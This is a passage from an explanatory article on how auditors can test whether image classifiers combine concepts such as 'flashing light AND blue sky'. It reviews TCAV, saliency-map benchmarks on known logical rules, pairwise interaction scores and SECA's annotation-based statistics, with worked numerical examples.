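# Testing whether a classifier combines specific concepts in its decisions

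## What a multi-concept query asks

A multi-concept query is a question about whether a trained image classifier uses two or more concepts together. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "ambulance" or "van". Concepts are properties that a person can name and recognise in the picture, such as a flashing light, an orange stripe or a blue sky. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs. Nobody writes down the rules they learn, so people have to investigate them afterwards, usually in terms of concepts.

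The running example comes from *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the explanation method SECA. An auditor wants to know whether a classifier recognises ambulances by the red cross and the flashing lights, or by something irrelevant in the background, like the blue sky. High accuracy would not answer this. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a car classifier that relies on the highway behind the car. It can score well as long as the test photographs resemble the training photographs, then fail badly on cars in other settings.

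The auditor asks whether the classifier relies on the sensible concepts or the silly one, but a classifier can also combine them. For example, it might output "ambulance" when a picture shows a flashing light under a blue sky, and hardly ever otherwise. Such a classifier would work well on photographs taken on sunny days but miss ambulances at night. An auditor who checked only the light would find that it matters and might stop there. The query "flashing light AND blue sky" would catch the problem.

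AND is true only when both concepts are present; a pair joined this way is a conjunction. OR is true when at least one is present, XOR when exactly one is, and NOT when a concept is absent. These operators make it possible to ask fairly specific questions about a classifier. Soilis (2020), in *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, a master's thesis that preceded SECA, gives the example of a network that labels pedestrians as male or female. With existing methods, he could check whether the network linked a bag with the label "female", but he found none that could handle a white bag together with long hair, or a white bag without long hair.

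### Explanations that take one concept at a time

Explanation methods are either local, explaining a classifier's prediction on one image, or global, explaining how it treats a whole class of images.

The best-known local explanation is the saliency map, a picture marking the pixels to which one prediction was most sensitive. It is usually computed by taking the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that when the ears are brighter in the map for one cat photograph than in the map for another, it is unclear how important ears are to "cat" in general. The user has to go through the maps one by one and can't choose which concept they highlight. For the ambulance query, a map that highlights both the lamp and the sky is also ambiguous, because it could come from a classifier that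 needs the two together or from one for which each adds a little by itself.

Kim and colleagues proposed a global method instead, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. The user supplies some pictures that show a concept, say stripes, and some random ones. Both sets go through the network as far as a chosen layer, and a simple linear classifier learns to tell the two sets of activations (the layer's output numbers) apart. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept vector *v*. For each image *x* of the class under study, TCAV then computes

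S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where *f(x)* stands for the layer's activations and *h* for the class score that the rest of the network computes from them. S(x) is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. Since random pictures also yield a vector of some kind, Kim and colleagues typically relearn the vector 500 times against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Only the sign of S(x) counts, as they note, so a concept that barely nudges every zebra towards "zebra" gets the same score as one that makes all the difference.

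With Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), the user does not have to choose the concepts. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cut the images of a class into patches at three resolutions, group the patches that the network represents similarly, discard outliers, and give each group a TCAV score. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo scored as important and the asphalt did not. A lamp and the sky above it will mostly fall in different patches, and so in different groups with separate scores. ACE also tends to drop rare things, such as Ghorbani and colleagues' example of a patch of grass that appears in a single police-van photograph.

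### Giving TCAV the whole combination

To test a flashing light under a blue sky as one concept in TCAV, the user needs example pictures that show both the light and the sky and share nothing else. The counterexamples should include lights without sky and sky without lights. If they are just random pictures, most will show neither, so the linear classifier can separate the two sets by the sky alone. The user would then have a vector labelled "light and sky" that represents only sky. Balayn and colleagues say that 50 to 150 example images are needed, which they call sometimes infeasible for combinations. Kim and colleagues used about 30 in some experiments, but for single concepts.

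Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show that TCAV scores can mislead when concepts are correlated. They generated three versions of a dataset of coloured, textured shapes. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely; in the second, only triangles were red; in the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle. The concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar as the association grew, and were nearly identical in the third version. In the second version, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of that class's definition.

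Nicolson and colleagues call that score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. That is good evidence that the network did not depend on red. It is weaker evidence that red played no part, since a small influence from red would also have left those answers correct. Either way, the TCAV score could not distinguish the two. If the photographs used for an ambulance classifier show flashing lights mostly under clear skies, the same confusion is likely.

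Even perfect example pictures may not be enough, because S(x) is linear in *v*. Suppose the layer represents the light along one direction and the sky along another. The vector for the pair will then lie roughly along their sum, so the sensitivity to the pair is just the two separate sensitivities added together and doesn't measure the combination. The pair can get a meaningful score of its own only if the layer has a separate direction for "light under a blue sky".

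### Four meanings of "relies on both"

Even with a better instrument, the auditor would have to decide what to measure, because "the classifier relies on both the light and the sky" can mean at least four things, and some can be true without the others.

The weakest meaning is association, where pictures with both concepts get the label "ambulance" more often than other pictures do. An auditor can establish this by counting, but may learn more about the photographs than about the classifier. For example, if a classifier uses the light and ignores the sky, but most of the ambulance photographs were taken on sunny days and most of the van photographs in an underground car park, the pair "light AND blue sky" will still be very strongly associated with the label "ambulance".

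Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, produced a mistake of this sort on purpose. They trained a network to recognise skin cancers on pictures that never showed a microscope lens, so it had no occasion to learn that concept. Then they audited it on collections in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe, which is a small classifier that tries to read a concept off a network's layer, assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance of the listed concepts. Their method, ICON, considers all the listed concepts jointly and kept the lens below 1%. But ICON still returns one share per concept, so it gives a better answer to the single-concept question and leaves the question about pairs unanswered.

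A stronger meaning is sufficiency, where the light and the sky together are enough for the answer "ambulance" but neither is enough alone. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely, starting from a vocabulary, the list of concepts that a method can mention. A sufficient set, which the paper calls an abductive explanation, is a set of concepts from the vocabulary such that removing any combination of the other concepts, including all of them, leaves the prediction unchanged. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it meets this condition.

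One can also mean that both concepts are necessary, so that removing either one, with everything else unchanged, changes the answer. The corresponding notion in Canizales and colleagues is the contrastive set, a smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction. If the classifier needs both concepts, the light and the sky are each a contrastive set on their own. A contrastive set made up of the pair means that the answer changes only when both are removed, so either concept was enough and the classifier follows an OR, not an AND. Canizales and colleagues observe that TCAV-style sensitivity scores do not show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient. Earlier methods that erase a concept from the network can test necessity, but only for one concept at a time.

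Sufficiency and necessity are different properties, and adding a third concept, the red cross, shows how they differ. Suppose a picture shows a light, a blue sky and a red cross, and the classifier's rule is "light AND (sky OR cross)". The light and the sky are sufficient together, and neither is sufficient alone, but removing the sky doesn't change the answer because the light and the cross still satisfy the rule. If the rule is instead "light AND sky AND cross", removing either the light or the sky changes the answer, but the two together are not sufficient because the rule also requires the cross.

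The last meaning is interaction, where the joint effect of the two concepts exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Interaction is a matter of degree, so it must be measured numerically.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose the auditor collects many pictures with only a flashing light, only a blue sky, both, or neither, and records how often the classifier labels each kind "ambulance". Here are invented rates for two classifiers, one that combines the concepts and one that merely adds their effects.

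| | Combining: no blue sky | Combining: blue sky | Adding: no blue sky | Adding: blue sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No light | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Light | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

In the combining classifier, a light without a blue sky raises the rate by 0.20, and a blue sky without a light does nothing. The separate effects sum to 0.20. Both concepts together raise the rate by 0.80, which leaves 0.60 that neither concept accounts for by itself. Medical statisticians meet the same arithmetic in trials that test two treatments at once, and Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, write it as

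interaction = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

Here p11 is the rate with both concepts, p10 the rate with the light only, p01 with the sky only and p00 with neither. The combining classifier gives 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.60. The adding classifier gives 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0. *Feature Interaction*, a textbook chapter, expresses the same idea by splitting the prediction into a constant, a term for each feature and an interaction term. For the combining classifier, these add up to 0.10 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.60 = 0.90.

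The adding classifier uses both concepts. Removing the sky from a picture that has both lowers the rate from 0.80 to 0.60, and removing the light lowers it to 0.30. An auditor who tested only by removal would correctly report that both concepts matter, but would not learn that each has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

Interaction also has a weakness, because its size depends on the scale. Walter and Belo stress that the absence of interaction on one scale implies its presence on another. If the effects are multiplied instead of added, the "adding" classifier does have an interaction, since 0.80 × 0.10 / (0.60 × 0.30) is about 0.44, where 1 would mean none. Similarly, a network might give one point for a light and one for a blue sky, and answer "ambulance" from one and a half points upwards. Its points add up without any interaction, but its labels follow a strict AND.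 Anyone who reports an interaction therefore has to state whether they measured it on the label, on the probability or on the score underneath. The combining classifier is a robust case because it shows an interaction on the multiplicative scale too, with a value of 3.

For classifiers that follow a strict logical rule, all four rates are 0 or 1. In the next table, *s* is the share of images with a blue sky, and the last column shows how much adding a light to every image changes the rate on average.

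| Rule for "ambulance" | Neither | Sky only | Light only | Both | Interaction | Average effect of the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light AND sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | s |
| Light OR sky | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − s |
| Light XOR sky | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 − 2s |
| Light AND NOT sky | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 − s |

OR and AND NOT have the same interaction and the same average effect of the light, so neither summary distinguishes the two rules, but the label's separate rates for the four combinations of light and blue sky do. XOR is the hardest case for any method that tests concepts one at a time. When half the images have blue sky, the light turns the label on as often as it turns it off, so its average effect is zero.

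### How a rare partner hides a concept

The running query is the AND row. Under a strict AND, adding a light changes the classifier's output in every image with a blue sky and in no others, so the average effect of the light is the share of images with a blue sky. If that share is 5%, the light has an average effect of 0.05 and will sit near the bottom of any ranking of concepts, even though the classifier never outputs "ambulance" without it.

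Epidemiologists have long known this. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a disease as the result of several component causes that are sufficient together, and conclude that the strength of one component depends on how common the others are. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, retell Rothman's example of phenylketonuria, an illness that requires both a mutated gene and a diet containing a certain amino acid. Everybody on Earth eats the amino acid, so the gene explains all the variation in who falls ill. On an imaginary planet with the same biology, where everybody has the mutation and diets differ, diet would explain all of it.

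A score for a single concept depends partly on the pictures the auditor happened to use. In a collection where every picture has a blue sky, a strict-AND classifier's decisions depend only on the flashing light, and the sky appears irrelevant. In a collection where every picture has a flashing light, the reverse is true. Softer classifiers show the same effect to a lesser degree. In the combining classifier, the average effect of the light is 0.20 + 0.60 × s, where s is the share of images with a blue sky. That comes to 0.26 when a tenth of the images have a blue sky and 0.74 when nine tenths do.

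### How few pictures show both

This suggests that the auditor should look at the four kinds of image separately, but it is hard to find enough of them. If flashing lights appear in 10% of the images and blue skies in 20%, independently of each other, then 2% of images show both. Balayn and colleagues annotated 300 images for each of their classification tasks. With these frequencies, a set of that size would contain about 216 images with neither concept, 54 with only the sky, 24 with only the light, and 6 with both.

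Six images are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the classifier answers "ambulance" on five of them, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.36 to above 0.99. For the combining classifier, the standard error of the interaction is roughly 0.16, and more than half of the variance comes from those six images. An interaction of 0.60 would still be clearly distinguishable from zero, but one of 0.20, which might matter a good deal to an ambulance service, would not. Adding a third concept that occurs in one image out of ten would bring the expected number of images with all three concepts below one.

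Interactions are easier to estimate in clinical trials because investigators can assign equal numbers of patients to the four groups. With 75 images of each kind, the auditor's standard error would fall to about 0.08. Walter and Belo nevertheless report that four-group trials are often too small to detect interactions. TCAV is also limited by the shortage of images that show both concepts. If 2% of photographs show both, finding 50 to 150 of them requires looking through roughly 2,500 to 7,500.

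When concepts are not independent, some combinations are still hard to find, but which ones are rare changes. If flashing lights appear mostly under blue skies, pictures with both become easier to find and pictures with a light under a grey sky become rarer. If the two never occur apart, two of the four rates in the formula cannot be estimated from existing pictures, and an auditor who wants to test the classifier on a light without a blue sky will have to make that picture.

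## Saliency maps tested on known logical rules

When photographs of some combinations are missing, a researcher can use artificial data that includes every combination. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, trained networks on short rows of numbers labeled by a known logical rule, then checked whether saliency methods gave high scores to the numbers the rule uses. With a real photograph, nobody knows what the classifier used, so people judge a saliency map by whether it highlights what they expected, even though the classifier may have reached its answer another way.

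### Rows of numbers with a known rule

Each number in a row stands for true or false. In the simplest datasets, 1 is true and −1 is false. The numbers feed into logic gates, such as a two-input AND gate, and a top-level gate combines the results into the label. Each row also contains a few numbers that have no effect on the label. These serve as a baseline, since any number needed to determine the label should score higher than they do.

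Schwenke and Atzmueller built 21 datasets this way. Some have a single gate with four inputs, some have two gates of the same type, and the largest combine AND, OR and XOR gates. In three of them the numbers take four values, of which −0.333 and 1 count as true, so a false value can be larger than a true one. Each dataset contains every possible row, up to 65,536.

The study tested small convolutional networks, the classic design for images, and small transformers, the design used in today's language models. About three quarters of them reached 100% accuracy, and the main results cover only those that made no mistakes on held-out rows. A network that is right on every possible row must compute the rule, whatever happens inside it, but a perfect score on photographs doesn't guarantee this.

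Which numbers a method should highlight depends on the row. If an AND gate is true, all its inputs are needed to explain why, but if it is false, one false input is enough. One true input is enough to explain a true OR gate, but explaining a false one requires all its inputs. Explaining a true XOR gate requires every input, including the false ones, because a second true input would flip the result.

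### How fourteen methods scored

The 14 methods fall into four families. Backpropagation methods trace the output backwards through the layers. CAM methods weight the activations of a late layer by their influence on the class. Attention methods are based on the weights a transformer uses to combine parts of its input. Perturbation methods alter the inputs and measure how the output changes.

In the table, "Missed" is the percentage of rows in which at least one needed number scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant one, averaged over all the datasets. The last three columns give each method's average rank among the 14 on datasets with only one type of gate. The ranks combine several tests, and lower is better.

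| Method | Family | Missed | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Backpropagation | 26% | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Backpropagation and CAM | 28% | 7.4 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Deconvolution | Backpropagation | 32% | 8.1 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| DeepLift | Backpropagation | 32% | 5.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| LRP-Rollout | Attention | 35% | 6.1 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| Feature Permutation | Perturbation | 35% | 7.8 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
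| LRP-Transformer | Attention | 36% | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| KernelSHAP | Perturbation | 45% | 7.7 | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| LRP-Full | Backpropagation | 46% | 9.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Grad-CAM | CAM | 46% | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Attention | Attention | 48% | 6.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | CAM | 50% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| SHAP-IQ | Perturbation | 52% | 5.8 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| LRP-Transformer CLS | Attention | 53% | 10.9 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

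Even the best method missed something in about a quarter of the rows. That is still well below the failure rate for random scores, which is five rows in six when two numbers are needed and two are irrelevant.

The ranks compare methods on the same gate, so they can't show whether a method handles XOR as well as AND. Schwenke and Atzmueller report that all the methods had trouble when XOR gates were present. SHAP-IQ ranked poorly on XOR even though it was designed to measure interactions. For these tests, Schwenke and Atzmueller reduced its pair scores to one score per input, which removes much of its advantage.

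### Which assumptions failed

People who use saliency maps usually assume that needed inputs score higher than irrelevant ones. This assumption failed for every family. They also assume that low-scoring inputs can be removed without losing anything important. To test that, Schwenke and Atzmueller masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant one, trained new networks on the rest, and compared their accuracy with what the remaining inputs logically allow.

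The new networks scored 22 to 54 percentage points above the logical maximum, depending on the method. Accounting for educated guesses about the masked numbers reduces the gap to between 4 and 21 points. The rest must come from the pattern of masking itself. For example, if a method tends to mask the sky in ambulance pictures and the lamp in van pictures, a new network can learn the label from the position of the masked area, without seeing either concept. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, had already found this effect with 12 methods on nine datasets. It was most consistent when the top-level gate was XOR and the numbers took four values.

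The families differed more on two other assumptions. One is that scores for relevant inputs should not rise and fall with scores for irrelevant ones, because the inputs are independent. Backpropagation methods violated this assumption most, followed by CAM methods and then perturbation methods. Plain attention had the lowest correlations in nearly every setting. Schwenke and Atzmueller left this test out of their rankings because they found the correlations hard to interpret.

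Scores should also be comparable between rows. To check this, they averaged the scores each input value received for each class and used the averages as weights to predict the network's answers. Weights from Integrated Gradients predicted only about 50% of the answers, so its scores probably don't mean the same thing in every row. Weights from plain attention, LRP-Rollout, LRP-Transformer and the two CAM methods predicted 60% to 69%, although most of these methods were worse than Integrated Gradients at finding the needed inputs in a single row.

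KernelSHAP rarely leaked information into the irrelevant inputs, but it missed needed ones in 45% of rows. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that the networks' outputs partly cause these errors. A network can get every label right while its output changes slightly when an irrelevant number changes, and a perturbation method detects that change.

### Why absent concepts disappear from the map

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, had earlier run a similar test on images. They set their network's weights by hand instead of training it, so they knew what every part of it computed. Their images are three-by-three grids of small coloured patterns, which play the role of concepts. One class requires a certain pattern in both of two cells (AND), and another requires it in exactly one of the two (XOR). Another class requires that pattern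 to be absent from four particular cells.

Take an XOR image with the pattern in cell A but not in cell B. The network computes XOR as

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

with a separate unit for each operator. The unit for "A AND B" adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and never outputs less than zero. Here that gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the unit is off. Gradient methods usually pass nothing back through a unit that is off, so they can't reach B by this route. Yet B matters, because a pattern there would switch the unit on and the label off.

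Brandt and colleagues argue that a correct map should therefore mark both cells. Of the 14 methods they tried, only DeconvNet, KernelSHAP and LIME did so, and only partially. DeconvNet marked B for the wrong reason. It passes back only positive signals, so it reached B through the OR unit, where a pattern in B would count in favour of the class. B actually matters through the NOT part, where its signal is negative and DeconvNet discards it.

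The class that requires four empty cells has a similar problem. All the units that would detect the pattern in those cells are off, and the class unit is on only because of a built-in constant. No method fully showed that the label depended on the missing pattern. A classifier that followed "light AND NOT sky" would present the same problem, because the map would have to mark a blue sky that isn't there.

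Integrated Gradients still got the best overall score in this benchmark, 0.94 out of 1. The score is weak evidence about XOR, since most of the test images belonged to other classes. Brandt and colleagues also note that the method works by darkening the image, which suits classes that require something to be present but not those that require something to be absent.

Saliency maps can also be inaccurate for trained image networks. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) put a T shape and an L shape into every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The label depended on whether one shape was brighter and the other darker, which is an XOR. The networks classified nearly every image correctly. But when the background was smoothly varying noise, a simple edge filter that ignores the network located the shapes better than nearly all of the 16 explanation methods. PatternNet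 and PatternAttribution did best on XOR, because they tend to recover both shapes in full. Even a perfect map would only highlight both shapes, though, so it would look the same if the rule were an AND.

### Working XOR by hand

First-order attribution gives one score to each feature. Second-order attribution gives one to each pair. The difference is easiest to see in a classifier with two inputs, where x₁ is 1 if the picture shows a flashing light and x₂ is 1 if it shows a blue sky. A simple formula for XOR is

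f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

which gives 0 for neither concept, 1 for either alone and 0 for both.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, often an input with nothing in it, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. Along the way it averages the gradient for each feature, then multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved. With an all-zeros baseline, the light's score is

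φ₁(x) = x₁ × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x₁(αx) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores of all features add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

For a picture with neither concept, (0,0), the inputs don't change along the line, so both scores are 0. For a picture with both, (1,1), the gradient for the light is 1 − 2x₂, which falls steadily from 1 to −1 along the line and averages 0. The gradient for the sky also averages 0, so both scores are again 0. The two pictures get identical explanations, even though the second contains two concepts that cancel each other out.

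In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) found the same tie in a neural network that represents XOR. Their method, Integrated Hessians, breaks the tie by applying Integrated Gradients twice. The light's score, x₁ − x₁x₂, is itself a function of the inputs, so the second application can measure how much the sky contributes to it. That contribution is −x₁x₂/2, which is 0 for the empty picture and −0.5 for the picture with both concepts. The light contributes the same amount to the sky's score. For that second picture, each concept's own effect is then 0.5, and the four numbers add up to zero, as completeness requires.

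The same calculation can be done for other rules. All the scores below are for a picture with both concepts.

| Rule | Formula | Score for light | Score for sky | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | x₁x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half a point for each | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| OR | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| XOR | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the ambulance query, the first three rows are a bigger problem than the XOR row, because a classifier that needs both concepts, one that needs either one and one that just adds points all get the same first-order scores. In all three cases the output rises from 0 to 1 and the two concepts play equal parts, so any complete method that treats them equally must give each a half. Only the pair score distinguishes the rules. It is a quarter of the interaction computed from the four rates, because Integrated Hessians assigns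 half of the interaction to the separate concepts and splits the other half equally between the two orderings of the pair.

When Schwenke and Atzmueller predicted the networks' answers from averaged pair scores instead of single-input scores, accuracy also improved, rising from 60% to 76% for attention. They point out that a simple explanation of an XOR of n inputs may require scores for groups of n inputs.

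Integrated Hessians relies on second derivatives, which are zero in the many networks built from straight-line pieces. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace the corners between pieces with smooth curves before computing the scores, without retraining the network. In a simulation with known interactions, their method was better at identifying the strongest pairs than every competitor except one, which takes much longer to run and is based on Shapley values, a game-theory method of dividing credit.

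*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents a method that detects interactions without derivatives. It computes the interaction between two features from the classifier's outputs for the four combinations of keeping each feature or replacing it with its baseline value. It does this once with the rest of the input intact and once with the rest replaced by the baseline. The number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of features.

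Tsang and colleagues also object to using an interaction as a measure of what a pair contributes. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" both lower the predicted rating, but together they lower it less than the sum of their separate effects. Their interaction is therefore positive, even though the pair lowers the rating. Tsang and colleagues use interactions only to find the pairs, then score each pair by its joint effect, which is how much it changes the output from the baseline. An auditor needs both the interaction and the joint effect, because the combining and adding ambulance classifiers have similar joint effects, 0.80 and 0.70, but only the combining one has an interaction.

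### An impossibility theorem

First-order scores can be unreliable even for simpler questions, such as whether the output responds to a small change in one feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a large group of methods, those that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the method that KernelSHAP approximates, satisfy both conditions.

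Suppose a user wants to know whether the output is flat or rising as one feature varies slightly around its current value, and has only the attribution scores to go on. Specificity is the probability of accepting "flat" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when "rising" is true, both taken for the worst possible model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

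for any way of reading the scores. A user who ignored the model and tossed a coin would do as well.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range in question. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

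For example, in a model with one feature, completeness forces the score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, a function that rises early and then stays flat gets a high score, although small changes around the input don't change the output. A function that dips and then rises steeply back to its starting level gets a score of zero, although it is very sensitive at the input. With more features, Bilodeau and colleagues can similarly change the function far from the input to give the score any value they like.

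This is a worst-case result, and real networks might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on simple tables of data, but on images they too were close to guessing. The theorem does not directly cover concepts that are either present or absent, because they can't vary continuously, but the tie between AND and OR shows that completeness causes problems for them too.

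The choice of baseline is another difficulty. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such score depends on choices like this one and that researchers should report those choices. In the XOR example, the light scored 0 in the picture with both concepts when the baseline was empty, but it scores −1 if the baseline is a blue sky without a light. Both scores are correct, but each compares the picture with a different baseline.

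Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. To test whether the output responds to a feature, the user tries random values of the feature near the current one and checks for a change. This never gives a false positive, and if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, the user can calculate how many trials are enough. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time, whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. By the same formula, five evaluations would be enough for one pixel, so the number of evaluations needed rises steeply with the number of features.

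For the ambulance query, the direct approach requires much less computation. It takes only four evaluations per picture, one for each combination of light and sky, provided the auditor can produce all four versions.

### Is XOR rare, and what exactly interacts?

Schwenke and Atzmueller doubt that strict XOR is common in images. An object class usually requires a combination of parts (AND), each of which can take many forms (OR), and one object seldom rules out another, so a picture with a dog can also contain a cat. On datasets that mix AND and OR gates, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP did best, with average ranks of 2.4 and 3.9. Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest this may explain why such methods often seem to work in practice.

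Strict XOR is probably rare in photographs, although Schwenke and Atzmueller base this claim on the general nature of images, not on measurements of image classifiers. But the ambulance query is an AND, and first-order scores can fail to distinguish an AND from an OR. Rules about absence may also be fairly common. A classifier separating ambulances from white vans could easily use the lack of a flashing light as evidence for "van".

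Pair scores would help with the first problem, but in a photograph each score is for a pair of pixels. An image of 64 by 64 pixels, the size Clark and colleagues used, has about 8.4 million pairs. Grouping pixels into patches reduces the number, but it doesn't show which concept each patch represents. A strong interaction between a patch on the roof and a patch near the top of the picture might involve the flashing light and the blue sky, or just as well the shape of the roof and the brightness of the background.

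Pair scores are easier to interpret for text because the features are words. Janizek and colleagues compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". The network that correctly classified it as positive had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". The network that classified it as negative had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". These scores make the second network's error easy to understand. To read pair scores for a photograph in the same way, someone must first identify which pixels show a flashing light and which show a blue sky.

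## Ambulances and vans: rules mined from annotated images

In SECA, Balayn and colleagues show annotators the parts of each photograph that most affected the classifier's answer and ask them to name what they see. They record the names in a table with one row per image and one column per concept. They can then answer a query about several concepts with ordinary statistics on the table.

### From photographs to a table

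The first step is to make a saliency map for each image in a random sample. Plain gradient maps are speckled, because the gradient jumps around from pixel to pixel, so Balayn and colleagues use a method called SmoothGrad. It adds random noise to several copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

Here M is the plain gradient map of an image and each ε is a new sample of random noise. Balayn and colleagues used ten noisy copies. Soilis chose gradients for the original version of the method because earlier studies had found that gradient maps change when the network's weights or training labels change, as an explanation of the network should.

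Annotators then look at the photograph next to a copy with the map laid over it. They draw a box around each highlighted thing and type a noun and some attributes, such as "cross" and "blue". Soilis let them type freely because a ready-made list might have made them miss things that weren't on it. He also hid the classifier's answer so that they would not look for things typical of an ambulance. In the main experiments, Balayn and colleagues annotated the images themselves.

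When people type freely, they use different words for the same thing. SECA corrects the spelling, groups words that people use in similar ways, and replaces each word with the most central one in its group. This merges "belly" with "stomach", but it ignores context, so it grouped a lobster's "antenna" with words about computer networks.

In the resulting table, a cell is 1 if the annotators named the concept in a highlighted area of that image, and 0 otherwise. An orange stripe puts a 1 in three columns: "stripe", "orange" and "orange-stripe". The third column is needed because a van with a blue stripe and an orange door would also get a 1 in both "stripe" and "orange".

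### One column and one test

To answer the query "flashing light AND blue sky", SECA adds a column that is 1 wherever both original columns are 1. NOT works the same way, by swapping the ones and zeros. Here are four invented images:

| Image | Flashing light | Blue sky | Light AND sky | Light AND NOT sky | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ambulance |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Ambulance |
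| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Van |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Van |

SECA tests the new column against the label the same way it tests a single concept. For example, Soilis reports that a stripe and a hood were highlighted together in 34% of the ambulance images and 3% of the moving-van images. With 150 images of each kind, the counts would be about as follows.

| | Ambulance | Van | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
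| Stripe AND hood | 51 | 5 | 56 |
| Not both | 99 | 145 | 244 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

If the pair had nothing to do with the label, the 56 images that have it would split evenly, 28 and 28, and the other 244 would split 122 and 122. The chi-square test measures how far the observed counts O are from these expected counts E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 23²/28 + 23²/28 + 23²/122 + 23²/122 ≈ 46.5

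Chi-square grows with the number of images, so SECA converts it into Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1:

V = √( χ² / (N × min(r − 1, c − 1)) )

N is the number of images, r the number of labels and c the number of values in the column. With two labels and two values, V is √(46.5/300) ≈ 0.39, the figure Soilis reports for this pair. V would be 0 if the pair were equally common in both classes, and 1 if the pair appeared in every ambulance image and no van image.

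SECA keeps a column if an association at least as strong as the column's would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With 300 images, a V of about 0.11 is enough, which is a low threshold for a method that runs so many tests. When Soilis allowed NOT in queries for a task of labelling pedestrians as male or female, his table produced 3,932 queries. About 200 of them would pass by chance even if none were related to the label. Balayn and colleagues list only results with a V of at least 0.2, which chance alone would produce about twice in 3,932 tests.

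SECA can also search for pairs the auditor hasn't specified. It tests the single concepts first, then builds AND columns from the ones that passed. This can miss the kind of pair the auditor is worried about. Take the combining classifier from the two-by-two example and a sample of 300 images, of which 60 show a blue sky, 30 a flashing light and 6 both. On average, V would be about 0.28 for the light, 0.07 for the sky and 0.32 for the pair. The sky fails its test, so SECA would build the pair only if the auditor requested it, even though the pair would have the highest score.

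### Rules and trees

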